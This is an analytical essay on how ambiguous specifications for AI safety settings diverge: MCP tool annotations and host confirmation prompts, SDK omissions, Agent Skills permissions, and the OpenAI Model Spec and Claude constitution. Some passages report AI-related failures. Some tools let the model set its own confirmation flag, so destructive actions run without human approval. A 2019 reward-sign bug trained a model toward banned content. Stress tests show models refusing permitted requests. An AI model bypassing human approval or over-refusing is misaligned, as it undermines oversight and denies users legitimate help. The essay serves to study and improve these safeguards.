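The rule also doesn't make clear whether the defaults still apply when a host disregards an untrusted server's annotations. Suppose such a server marks `delete_folder` as read-only. One programmer discards the label and treats the tool as unannotated, so the cautious defaults apply and the host asks for confirmation. Another ignores the defaults along with the label, so the host runs the tool like any other. The first reading fits the cautious defaults better, but the text doesn't rule out the second.

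Some hints need more trust than others. A false label is dangerous if it removes a confirmation prompt, but if it adds one, the user at worst has to make an extra click. A host could therefore safely accept any server's label that its tool is destructive. The blog addresses only the first case, noting that skipping a confirmation makes sense only if the client trusts `readOnlyHint`. A client that followed the schema's advice literally would also ignore the label that a tool is destructive.

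The blog reports that most clients treat installing a server as the sign that the user trusts it and make no finer distinction. In *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, by contrast, developers reported that ChatGPT labelled their tools "write" and asked for permission every time, although they had set `readOnlyHint` to true. ChatGPT might have had a bug, or it might have been designed not to rely on the label. MCP allows clients to disregard the label, so the developers couldn't tell from the specification whether anything had gone wrong.

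The four flags have not changed since the compromise. The July 2026 release rebuilt much of the protocol, but none of the revisions in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) affects them. The blog listed five proposals for new annotations or related features, including `secretHint`, `unsafeOutputHint` and `trustedHint`. Judging by their names, `true` would signal risk in the first two and safety in the third, so the flags' polarity would remain mixed.

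A group led by engineers from GitHub and OpenAI is now reviewing such proposals together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, lets the group recommend changes but not make them. One open question is whether an annotation should be able to change from one call to the next. A tool that runs database commands might read a table in one call and delete it in another, so a fixed flag can only describe the worst case. The group is also considering a way for a client to check a particular call before making it.

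### Most hosts ignore the destructive flag

The blog describes confirmation prompts as the most common use of annotations today, but Yao and colleagues found that few hosts use `destructiveHint` for these prompts. They studied the source code of 41 popular open-source projects (25 applications and 16 SDKs for building agents) to see what each does by default before an ordinary MCP call. An AI coding agent traced the code, and a second agent from another company agreed with it on all 20 projects it checked.

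| Default behaviour | Hosts and SDKs |
|---|---|
| Asks before ordinary calls | 7 |
| Decides from the annotations (Codex CLI) | 1 |
| Lets a language model decide (Qwen Code) | 1 |
| Has no approval step | 32 |

In 39 of the 41 hosts, setting `destructiveHint` to true changed nothing. Seven of them prompt for approval regardless of the flag, and the other 32 have no approval step and ignore it. `readOnlyHint` has slightly more influence, since the code editor VS Code skips its prompt for tools marked read-only. The blog may still be right that approval prompts are the most common use of annotations, if hosts rarely use them for anything.

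None of the 32 necessarily violates the specification, which says that there SHOULD always be a person who can refuse a tool call and that applications SHOULD show confirmation prompts. All 16 SDKs are in this group, understandably, because their makers don't know what applications developers will build with them. Twelve of the SDKs offer an approval option or a place to add one. But a developer who assumes that the SDK already shows confirmation prompts will ship an application without them.

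Some server authors also assume that hosts will check destructive calls. A server for QGIS, a mapping program, skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". From a sample of 1,000 registered projects, Yao and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation. They also estimate that about 70 per cent of destructive tools lack a destructive annotation, although the 95 per cent interval is wide, from 43 to 88.

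They then paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications. In 60.7 per cent of the pairs, the tool would run without approval. If every host asked for approval unless a tool was marked read-only or non-destructive, as MCP's defaults imply, the figure would fall to 5.4 per cent. This is strong evidence that the defaults would prevent most of these unapproved runs if hosts applied them.

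The 5.4 per cent figure is somewhat low because it leaves out destructive tools that the researchers' search program missed. Including them raises the figure for all 41 hosts and SDKs to at least 10.6 per cent. The remaining tools are those whose own flags mark them as safe. Yao and colleagues treat these flags as wrong, but some may be correct under MCP's narrower definition of "destructive".

Applying the defaults would also produce many more prompts. For tools that the search program mistook for destructive ones, the share of pairs in which the application asks for approval would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 per cent. Users who have to approve nearly every call may stop reading what they approve. Server authors could prevent many of these prompts by labelling their harmless tools, but they have little reason to while most hosts ignore the labels.

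A server can also ask the user directly by sending the host a question to display, which MCP calls elicitation. This works only if the host supports it. The specification has no rule on whether a server that can't ask should proceed or refuse, and programmers have handled this case differently. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that ask by default before doing something destructive. When the host can't display the question, 38 of them refuse and 30 go ahead. The other 100 fall back on a confirmation flag that the model can set itself, so no person has to agree.

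A server can refuse a request with a standard error, which the schema defines for requests that need a feature the host lacks. The schema uses elicitation as its example. But refusing every time would be a nuisance, because the server can't detect whether the host has already asked the user for approval. If all destructive tools required elicitation, 71 per cent of the pairs with applications would end in a refusal, including some where the user had just approved the action.

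### Are conditional rules optional?

The annotations are a small part of MCP, and developers leave out other parts too. In *Compatibility at a Cost*, Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) compared the June 2025 specification with all ten official SDKs. They divided the text into 275 clauses and used a program to find the relevant code in each SDK. A language model then judged whether the code implemented each clause, and found 1,270 omissions in about 2,750 checks.

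Yang and colleagues blame the wording. By their count, only 59 clauses, or 21.5 per cent, are unconditional MUSTs. They treat the rest as optional, including 78 conditional MUSTs, and conclude that developers mostly comply with the mandatory rules but often skip the optional ones.

A conditional MUST is mandatory whenever its condition is met. For example, when a program receives a notification, a type of one-way message in MCP, it MUST NOT reply, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Most safety rules take this form. "A program MUST treat an absent field as true" applies only when the field is absent, but it is still a requirement.

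The researchers' view has some merit, because MCP lets developers leave out whole components, and a component's rules don't apply to a program without it. But such a program hasn't left out anything it was required to include. If all MUSTs count as binding, they make up 137 of the 275 clauses, and the other 138 still leave developers plenty of freedom.

The figures for omissions do more damage to the argument, even with the researchers' own categories.

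| Kind of clause | Clauses | Omissions across ten SDKs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional MUST | 59 | 275 of 590 | 46.6% |
| Everything else | 216 | 995 of 2,160 | 46.1% |

Most omissions involve "optional" clauses only because most clauses are in that category. Developers skipped the strictest rules just as often as the others. The paper reports a total of 1,015 optional omissions, but its figures for the ten SDKs add up to 995. It also gives both 211 and 202 for the PHP SDK. These discrepancies are too small to change the comparison.

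On this evidence, turning more SHOULDs into MUSTs would not by itself make SDKs more complete. Omissions vary much more between SDKs than between keywords. The tool reported 80 omissions in the Go SDK and around 200 in the PHP one, which suggests that how much work people have put into an SDK matters more than the specification's wording.

Human reviewers checked 20 of the omissions the tool reported in each SDK and found that 14 per cent were wrong overall, and 35 per cent for Python. They also checked 20 clauses in each SDK that the tool had marked as implemented, and found that 13.5 per cent were missing. The two kinds of error roughly cancel out in the total, so 1,270 is a fair estimate of the number of omissions, but the list of which clauses are missing is less reliable.

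### Almost every omission labelled exploitable

Yang and colleagues used another language-model program to judge which of the 1,270 reported omissions an attacker could exploit. It selected 1,265, or 99.6 per cent. That figure must be too high, because the reviewers' results imply that about 180 of the 1,270 were not omissions at all. The program was therefore not distinguishing dangerous cases from harmless ones.

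The test is too easy to pass. A missing clause counts if its absence lets someone control a message's content or timing. Protocol clauses are mostly about what to send and when, so almost any missing clause qualifies. One example is the recommendation to let developers configure how often a program sends "ping" messages to check a connection. The Python SDK's maintainers agreed that this was missing, but gave it a low priority.

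The response to the researchers' reports is better evidence. Maintainers acknowledged 20 of the 26 reports, including five that the Python team gave high priority. Three of the 26 went through MCP's private security channel, and maintainers confirmed all three. In the public reports, the researchers deliberately left out how someone might exploit the problem, so those acknowledgements confirm that the clauses were missing but are weaker evidence of the danger. The maintainers also invited the researchers to contribute to MCP's planned conformance tests.

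An omission in an SDK also doesn't always reach the finished product. Under the specification, a server that has promised to announce changes to its list of tools SHOULD do so. The TypeScript SDK sends the announcement automatically. The Python SDK had a function for sending it but never called that function when a tool changed. A careful developer could call it, but one who had moved from TypeScript might not realise they needed to. Both SDKs arguably conform, but without that call, a client learns about new tools from the TypeScript server and not from the Python one.

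### Does "allowed" mean limited or pre-approved?

Some agents also read safety settings from files. Agent Skills, a format that Anthropic released as an open standard in December 2025, packages instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. A skill can include a field called `allowed-tools`, which the format's specification describes as a list of pre-approved tools that the agent can run without asking. The field's name, however, suggests that the agent can use only the listed tools.

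The two readings have opposite effects. Someone writing a code-review skill might list only a tool for reading files, hoping this will stop the agent from editing them.

| How the product treats `allowed-tools` | Reading a file | Editing a file |
|---|---|---|
| As pre-approval | Runs without asking | Follows the user's normal permission settings |
| As a limit | Follows the user's normal permission settings | Blocked |
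| Ignores it | Follows the user's normal permission settings | Follows the user's normal permission settings |

As the specification defines it, the field lets the agent act without asking for permission but doesn't block anything. If the user's settings already let the agent edit files, it can still do so during the review. The specification describes the field as experimental and says support may vary between products, so an author can't rely on the pre-approval either. Anyone who wants to prevent edits has to do so in the host's permission settings.

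## Do written rules for an AI model's behaviour diverge in the same way?

Programmers write the code that handles a field such as `allowed-tools`, so a vague definition leads them to write different code. The language model inside an agent also has written rules, but its developer trains the model to match them instead of having programmers translate them into code. The developer sets out these rules in a document describing how the model should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models.

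OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", which could also describe an RFC. Like an RFC, it has hard rules, which apply whatever anyone asks, and defaults, which apply unless a developer or user wants something else. Hints in the conversation can override a default about tone, but only an explicit instruction can override one about truthfulness. Every rule has an authority level, and if two rules conflict, the one with the higher level applies.

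### How a rule becomes behaviour

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method called Constitutional AI. A copy of the model criticises an answer using a randomly chosen principle, and the model rewrites the answer. Later, a model judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and further training favours the answers it chose.

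Both steps involve interpretation. Under a rule to minimise harm, the judging model might count only physical injury in one conversation and include damage to someone's reputation in the next. Unlike a program that implements an RFC incorrectly, a trained model doesn't reliably make the same mistake every time, and a reviewer can't trace the mistake to a line of code.

OpenAI gives several other reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec. Training can lag behind the text, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. Training also can't cover every situation, and a model that gave the right answers in training may have done so for unintended reasons and may behave differently elsewhere.

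The Model Spec deliberately leaves some latitude. For many hard cases, it lists considerations to weigh, such as whether an action is reversible, instead of giving a mechanical rule. But OpenAI also says its rules should be precise enough for one reader to write an answer that another recognises as clearly following or breaking them, even if some borderline cases still require judgement.

### The flipped sign of 2019

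Training can turn a clear instruction upside down. In 2019 OpenAI researchers were training a language model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. People judged possible continuations, and a second model learned to predict their judgements. Training then pushed the language model to maximise

r − β · KL

where r is the predicted rating, KL measures how far the model's writing has drifted from its original, natural style, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

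According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a bug introduced while reorganising the code flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Training therefore maximised −r − β · KL, which favoured the worst-rated text that still read like natural language.

The researchers had told the people judging the text to rate sexually explicit content very low. The model soon produced only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They later suggested letting any judge stop the process, like the cord that workers can pull on a Toyota production line.

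The instruction was explicit, and the mistake was in the code. With the reward inverted, more careful judges would only have trained the model more consistently toward the wrong behaviour. Rewriting the instructions would not have fixed this mistake or the similar ones in OpenSSH, where the code lacked an "equals zero", and GitHub's MCP server, where a "not" was dropped.

### Stress-testing with conflicting values

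To look for faults in the text itself, researchers at Anthropic, Thinking Machines Lab and elsewhere wrote requests that pitted one reasonable value against another. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, worked as follows:

1. They took a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs.
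2. Two Claude models and OpenAI's o3 wrote requests in which an answer would have to trade one value against the other. One request asked for an exciting story about 14-year-old shoplifters with no moral lesson.
3. The models also wrote versions in which the user already leaned towards one of the values. This left more than 410,000 requests after the researchers removed refusals and incomplete attempts.
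4. Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, one from Google and one from xAI.
5. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing the value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and matched each real answer to a point on the scale.

The disagreement score for a request is the larger of two standard deviations, one for the models' scores on each value. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when half the models score 6 and half score 3. In a varied set of 300,000 requests, at least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

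Disagreement alone doesn't show whether the text caused it. Zhang and colleagues therefore had three models judge, by majority vote, whether answers from the five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. An answer failed if the judges found it non-compliant or couldn't decide.

| 1,000 requests drawn from | All five answers pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole set | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
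| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's five | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most to their argument because if five different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could have followed them. All five answers broke the rules almost five times as often when OpenAI's models disagreed as in the whole set.

However, failures of every kind were more common in those cases. Among requests with at least one failure, all five answers failed in 4.6 per cent of cases in the whole set and 6.2 per cent when OpenAI's models disagreed. This is a small difference for samples of this size. It still counts in the researchers' favour, because varied answers have more chances to meet a clear rule, so the share might have been expected to fall. Even at the highest levels of disagreement, all five failed only 9.7 per cent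 of the time. Disagreement is therefore useful for deciding which cases to examine, but most cases found this way have at least one acceptable answer.

The researchers then read examples, including requests for information that had a plausible research use but also carried some risk. Refusing broke the rule to "assume best intentions", while answering could break a safety rule. The Model Spec didn't list these risks, so a gap in one rule led to a conflict with another. In another example, about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one answer stressed fairness and another the market. The judges found that both broke the rule to be objective, but it is hard to say what a neutral answer would have been.

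The study also counts as a weakness some variation that the specification may deliberately allow. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer forms of protection and others offered no alternative, and all the answers complied with the specification. Suggesting alternatives is more helpful, but a specification that permits both responses is not necessarily flawed, just as an RFC is not necessarily flawed because it makes a feature optional.

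### Which disagreements point to the text?

The main objection to comparing all twelve models is that they don't follow the same document. If Claude refuses a request and GPT-4.1 accepts it, that may be because Anthropic and OpenAI want different things.

Comparing only OpenAI's models removes most of this problem. But outsiders still don't know which edition of the Model Spec OpenAI used to train a given model, as Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. The models also differ in size and ability. GPT-4.1 and its "mini" version strongly disagreed on 10,160 requests, even after the researchers thinned out similar ones, and a smaller model might well misapply a clear rule.

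Models can also agree on a response that seems to break their specification. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues judged that this broke the rule to present views from across the spectrum, and noted that an example in the Model Spec calls for writing a tobacco company's business plan without moralising. Either the models gave more weight to rules about accuracy, or training had failed to instil a fairly clear instruction. Searching only for disagreement between models would have missed this case.

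The three judges provide a better comparison because each assessed the same answers using the same complete text. This is the nearest equivalent here to giving independent programmers one RFC. Pairs of judges agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of 5,000 answers. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In one case a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote one. One judge, o3, passed the answer because everything in it was true, but another, Claude 4 Sonnet, failed it because leaving out established science made it unreliable. Both are defensible readings of a rule about factual accuracy. Claude 4 Sonnet failed 48 per cent of all the answers, against about 36 per cent for each of the other judges, so some of the disagreement probably came from how strict each judge was.

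OpenAI's standard was that readers should usually agree on whether an answer follows the rules. These results fall well short of that, although the researchers had chosen borderline requests, where OpenAI expects judgement calls.

| Comparison | Same text for everyone? | Other possible causes of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve models from four companies | No | Different documents and training |
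| OpenAI's five models | Roughly, but perhaps different editions | Size, age and training |
| Three judges applying the Model Spec | Yes | Some judges are stricter |
| Five judges applying a single rule (He and colleagues) | Yes | Some judges are stricter |
| One judge told to read a rule in twelve ways (He and colleagues) | Yes | The researchers' choice of the twelve ways |

### Reading rules like statutes

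Courts have long dealt with laws that reasonable people read differently. He et al. borrowed two legal remedies for this, rewriting unclear rules and telling judges how to interpret them.

They measured inconsistency with entropy. Suppose several judges decide whether an answer complies with a rule, and let p(y) be the share who reach verdict y. The disagreement is

D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

With two possible verdicts, D is 0 if all the judges agree and 1 if they split evenly. With five judges, one dissenter gives a D of 0.72, and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

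The researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude and had five openly available models apply them to real conversations with chatbots. For 20 of the rules, at least one model's verdict differed from the others' in more than half the conversations. For a rule about showing a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 per cent of conversations.

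These results apply to the researchers' paraphrases of Anthropic's rules. The original rules asked a model to choose the better of two answers, but the researchers turned them into absolute requirements beginning "Your response must". This change matters because a judge can often tell which of two answers is kinder without being able to tell whether either is kind enough.

Next, they gave all five judges the same strategy for interpreting the rule, such as keeping narrowly to its words or considering its broader purpose. They tried twelve strategies on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. The judges disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on every rule when they had no strategy. Agreement improved under many of the strategies for some rules and under only a few for others.

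To test rewriting, the researchers had one judge apply each rule in all twelve ways. Another model proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for those that reduced disagreement without changing the meaning much. They then tested these wordings on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

| Subject | Original duty | Revised duty | D before | D after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | Discourage and oppose them | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
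| Privacy, property and similar rights | Respect them | Don't infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | Respect it | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | Minimise them | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | Minimise them | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three revisions replace a duty to do something with a duty to avoid something. If a user asks for a pancake recipe, the recipe does nothing to "discourage and oppose" torture, so a literal judge could fail it, while a more relaxed one would pass it because torture never came up. Both would pass it under the revised rule. The original wording seems to have lacked something like a default for conversations where the subject doesn't come up, and the revision added one.

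It also changed the rule, since an answer that described torture neutrally would meet the new wording but arguably not the old. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. The paper discusses this possible shift but swaps the two versions, saying that the revised rule is the one that requires answers to oppose torture.

The last two revisions are harder to explain. The disagreement almost vanished, though telling a model to "prioritise actions that reduce" risks doesn't seem much clearer than telling it to "minimise" them. Perhaps the new wording happened to suit the one model that acted as judge. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts don't guarantee that a rule means what its writer intended. D would be 0 even if every judge misread a rule, as long as they all misread it in the same way.

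### Contradictions in the text itself

Two follow-ups from 2026 look for faults in the wording more directly. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) still uses disagreement among judges, but traces each disagreement to a particular section and drafts a correction for a person to approve. Xie and colleagues audited the August 2026 edition of the Model Spec for sets of rules that no single answer could satisfy, without comparing models' behaviour.

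They divided the document into 405 rules, each with a condition and a required behaviour, and grouped related rules at the same authority level. They ignored conflicts between levels because the higher level takes precedence. Claude Opus 5 then searched each group for contradictions. To report one, it had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules applied, and show that nothing else in the relevant text resolved the conflict.

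Without these requirements, the same model reported 221 contradictions in the same groups, and human reviewers confirmed only three. With them, it reported 13, and the reviewers confirmed five. When the researchers gave the model the whole document in a single prompt, it reported 16, all of them wrong. An exception or example elsewhere resolved most of the apparent contradictions, which is a reason to be cautious about any claim that two quoted rules conflict.

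In one of the five, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", for another program to process. One rule forbids comments here, and another calls for pointing out false premises. As with a fork in a protocol, one model could follow the first rule and another the second, and their outputs would differ. In another case, a local law requires the model to leave something out and forbids it from admitting the omission. The Model Spec requires the model both to obey the law and to disclose the omission.

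Some of the other confirmed cases are weaker. In one, a model *may* be polite to avoid worsening someone's worries about body image, but it must not flatter. A model that never uses the permission satisfies both rules. In another, a model must leave a user's text unchanged, but code should "typically" run, which allows exceptions. Both passages could still mislead a reader, but they don't quite fit the researchers' own definition of a contradiction. The Model Spec's developers responded positively to all five reports and began discussing them.

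### Five values and fewer detailed rules

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

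According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the foundational value is faithfulness, which means understanding and helping with what matters to people, within the boundaries OpenAI sets. Minimising harm includes respecting firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable results of an action. Honesty covers what the model knows, does and is unsure of. Supporting human agency means helping people understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attention to everyone affected. OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules but kept a chain of command for resolving conflicts.

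Precise rules make behaviour easier to predict and check, but they can leave gaps, and each new rule may conflict with existing ones. The 405 rules in the August edition form more than 80,000 pairs. Five values form only ten pairs, but they will often conflict, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. When they do, their wording can't determine which should take priority.

OpenAI had itself argued for precision in March. It said that "be honest" is a good value but not a complete way to reach a decision, and that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable and act more independently. The October edition still has the hard limits, so it doesn't abandon that view. The passage Mowshowitz quotes from it warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases nobody anticipated, and that a model that privately decides what people "really" want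 replaces their judgement with its own.

Human legal systems also use broad standards, and He and colleagues don't regard all ambiguity as a mistake. But courts have precedents and appeals to keep judges' readings consistent, and the training methods that He and colleagues examined had no equivalent. OpenAI compares its document to a constitution supplemented by case law, with explicit rulings on difficult cases, which makes the examples especially important. In March it wrote that good examples should expose difficult conflicts and take a clear stance on them. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the October examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

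The new edition still contains some rules that work like safety flags. One requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. This cautious default has the highest authority level. But OpenAI also lowered the authority level of its general guidance on controlling side effects, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though it may make little practical difference given what users could already do.

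## How should a safety flag be written?

OpenAI's rule on side effects has a cautious default and a stated way to override it. Several organisations have published advice on giving ordinary settings the same qualities. Most of this advice covers settings in general, so someone drafting a safety flag has to check that it still holds when a wrong value removes a protection, a case in which two of the most common rules conflict.

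### Name and polarity

W3C's *Web Platform Design Principles* (2026), a guide for people who design browser features, recommends names that make the default behaviour obvious "without being named negatively", and says a default of false is "strongly preferred" for booleans. For example, one browser function runs code whenever an event such as a click happens, and has an option called `once` that is false by default. The name `repeat` would have needed a default of true, and `noRepeat` would have been negative.

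Google's *Enumerations* is stricter about a boolean's default, which "must be false". If a protection should normally be on, its flag must therefore be true when the protection is off, which pushes designers towards a negative name. Google's *Field names* gives `disabled` as an example of a well-formed boolean name. The table applies these rules to `confirm_delete` from the invented file-storage protocol.

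| Name | Value that keeps the question | Defaults to false? | Avoids a negative name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `confirm_delete` | true | No | Yes |
| `confirmation_disabled` | false | Yes | No |
| `delete_immediately` | false | Yes | Yes |

Like `once`, the last name describes the exception in positive words. But it no longer mentions the question, and a reader might think it means the folder skips the recycle bin.

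MCP's `destructiveHint` defaults to true, which both W3C and Google advise against. The schema contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, so a flag called `additiveHint` that defaults to false could have carried the same information. A client that treated every absent flag as false would then have asked before deleting.

W3C justifies its naming rule with examples rather than measurements, and experiments on negation only partly support it. The case for making false the safe value is stronger, because Go and proto3 default to false when no value is set. Where the two rules conflict, a safe default probably matters more than a name that reads well.

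W3C also recommends setting the default to whatever most developers will choose. That is a poor test for a safety flag if most developers would rather skip the check. W3C's own order of priorities puts users' needs before those of web page authors, so the flag's default should protect users.

### Two values or a named list?

Kubernetes' *api conventions* tells designers to "think twice" about booleans, because many ideas that start as yes-or-no grow into a small set of options. Protocol Buffers' *Proto Best Practices* recommends a boolean only if the field will have two states "for all time, not just now and the near future". *Enums format* (2025), a set of design rules from the software company Kong, recommends a named list of values even when there are only two.

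Safety settings often come to need more than two values. OpenSSH needed more than "yes" and "no" for root logins, and a host might ask the user about every tool call, none, or only the destructive ones. In 2020, Google Cloud replaced a standard boolean, `deleted`, with a field that records the time of deletion.

Named values also make polarity easier to see. W3C points to a browser setting whose values are "classic" and "module", which could have been a boolean but is clearer as text. A programmer who reads `before_delete = "ask"` does not have to reverse a negative to understand it. This advice rests on designers' experience, and the guides give reasons for it but no error rates.

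The drawback is that old software will receive values added after its release. According to Protocol Buffers, an older program may treat such a value as unset and use the default, or the first value on the list if there is no default. Suppose the file store's list starts with `NEVER_ASK`, and a later version adds `ASK_IF_SHARED`. An older store could receive the new value, fall back to `NEVER_ASK` and delete the folder without asking.

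Google and Protocol Buffers therefore recommend starting the list of values with a placeholder whose name ends in `_UNSPECIFIED`. The specification still has to define what a program does when it receives the placeholder. For a deletion, the cautious rule is that the program asks before deleting anything.

### Absent, null and unknown

Google's *Unset field values* advises designers to avoid relying on the difference between a default value and an unset one. It concludes that in practice only numbers should have the `optional` label, which preserves that difference. Kubernetes's *api conventions* do nearly the opposite by requiring a Go pointer for every optional field that has no built-in empty value, so that software can tell false from unset.

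The newer editions of Protocol Buffers are closer to Kubernetes on this point, as their *Language Guide (editions)* shows. Google's guidance is also inconsistent, since *Enumerations* describes telling false from unset in Protocol Buffers as impossible, while *Unset field values* explains how to do it.

Google's approach works for a safety flag if false is the safe value and every message contains the complete settings. A partial update can lose a value that was deliberately set to false. For these updates, Protocol Buffers' *API Best Practices* suggests either listing the fields to change or creating a separate request for each kind of change. Separate requests are easier to monitor and secure, so they suit a setting that turns off a protection.

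Null needs its own rule. Thryv (2025), which adapts Google's design rules, uses null as the empty value of an optional list, where Google would use the placeholder. Kubernetes reports each condition of running software as True, False or Unknown, and treats a missing condition as Unknown. How programs respond to Unknown depends on the condition, so a safety flag would also need a rule for what to do when its value is Unknown.

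The Kubernetes *api conventions* also recommend that servers write default values into stored records instead of leaving the fields blank, so an administrator can see which value applies. They warn against defaults that depend on another field, because someone who changes that field may have to remember to change the defaulted one too. Android's old rule for `exported` had this weakness.

Changing a default later is risky under any of these schemes. Kubernetes' *api changes* classifies changing the meaning of a default as incompatible. Protocol Buffers advises almost never changing a default, because clients and servers update at different times and would read the same missing value differently until both had updated.

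A required field avoids the need for a default, but Protocol Buffers removed required fields from proto3, partly because years after a field stops being useful, people may still have to set it to a meaningless zero. A server can still reject a request that omits an important setting, as in one of the Protocol Buffers examples. The server's developers can relax that check later without changing the message format.

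### One binding statement

A flag's description often appears in a summary, a definition and an example, and any of these can contradict the others. The IESG advises keeping requirement keywords out of abstracts, examples and figures, and generally out of appendices. Some readers' software doesn't display figures. The second CAA specification follows the same principle by dropping the early summary that seemed to give the critical flag the value 1.

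Jacobsen and colleagues draw similar lessons from RPKI. They recommend defining a term before making rules about it, which would have helped with the undefined word "field". They also recommend concrete limits. One RFC calls for "some kind of bound" on validators' work, and none of the three validators limits how many child servers one certificate holder can create.

Their broadest recommendation is to require fewer checks. RPKI certificates have 29 mandatory fields and attributes, which produced 38 of the 61 differences between validators. The content of the statements that authorise routes has only four fields, which produced five differences. This suggests that fewer checks lead to fewer differences, but certificates also rely on outside standards and libraries, which may explain part of the gap.

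Rules spread over several documents are harder to keep consistent. W3C advises anyone who has to modify another specification to quote the passage they are changing and mark the change as temporary until the original's editors adopt it. This works best when the original can change. RFC 8360 could have quoted the 2012 passage it was replacing and still missed the 2014 amendment, because the amendment left the 2012 text unchanged.

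To help with this problem, Jacobsen and colleagues built a tool that follows references between RFCs and uses a language model to collect every definition of a term. It found all the definitions of the field that holds a network's number, and from these the researchers saw that the format allowed numbers no network could have.

The researchers' diagnosis rests on evidence, but their remedies rest more on judgement, because they did not try out a corrected text on programmers.

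### What the receiver does about a conflict

A rule that only forbids something leaves the receiver to decide what to do when it happens anyway. *Simplified Language for Specifying Interoperability* (Thomson, 2025) recommends specifying how the other party reacts, such as with a fatal error. In the file-storage protocol, "A store MUST reject a request in which `confirm_delete` is neither true nor false" is clearer than "A sender MUST NOT put text in `confirm_delete`", which doesn't specify what the store does if it receives text. W3C likewise asks authors to describe how to handle faulty input, although the web has traditionally accepted it where possible.

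Even "reject" can be unclear. RPKI servers publish a notification file that lists updates, each with a hash. If an update doesn't match its hash, RFC 8182 requires the validator to "reject the file", but one passage suggests that this means only the update, while another suggests that it means the whole notification file. When Jacobsen and colleagues tested this, the validators Routinator and Fort downloaded a full copy of the data, while rpki-client kept its old copy. Drafters should therefore state what the receiver must reject and what it must do next.

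Two valid instructions can conflict. For example, an RPKI server can send an unsigned instruction to remove an object that a signed list still includes, and RFC 8182 doesn't specify which takes precedence. The validator Fort removed the object and then rejected the list because the object was missing, but the other two validators followed the signed list. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that overlapping mechanisms need an explicit order of precedence. MCP provides one for two of its flags by making `destructiveHint` meaningless when `readOnlyHint` is true.

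Under Kubernetes' rules, software that fills in defaults must never replace a value the user supplied. If the value is invalid, the user gets an error. The same rule for safety flags would prevent software from silently reversing a user's deliberate choice.

### When is SHOULD acceptable?

Warren Kumari told working-group chairs in a June 2024 note that the IESG wanted it to be clear when every SHOULD applies (quoted in Andy, 2024). The IESG made this request more formal in a 2025 statement. In *Question about BCP 14 / RFC 8174*, a contributor to an IETF mailing list suggested how to handle exceptions. The table combines the advice from both.

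| Why the author hesitates to write MUST | What to write instead |
|---|---|
| There are known exceptions | MUST, followed by "unless" and the exceptions |
| There may be exceptions that nobody has thought of | SHOULD, with the reason and what the other party does if a program departs from it |
| Older software behaves differently | MUST for new software, which SHOULD also accept the old behaviour; or SHOULD, with compatibility as the only excuse |
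| It is only a preference | MAY, or no keyword |
| The author doesn't want to commit | Not a good reason for SHOULD |

To allow for the unattended backup server, an author could write that a program MUST get the user's confirmation before deleting a folder unless an administrator has configured it to run without a user. This is more precise than SHOULD, because it doesn't let a desktop program skip this step for convenience.

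A specification can use MUST to require a confirmation question, because the original rules for keywords such as MUST and MAY also allow them for limiting harmful behaviour. The IESG suggests MAY when a choice doesn't affect whether programs can work together, but that is the wrong test for a safety flag.

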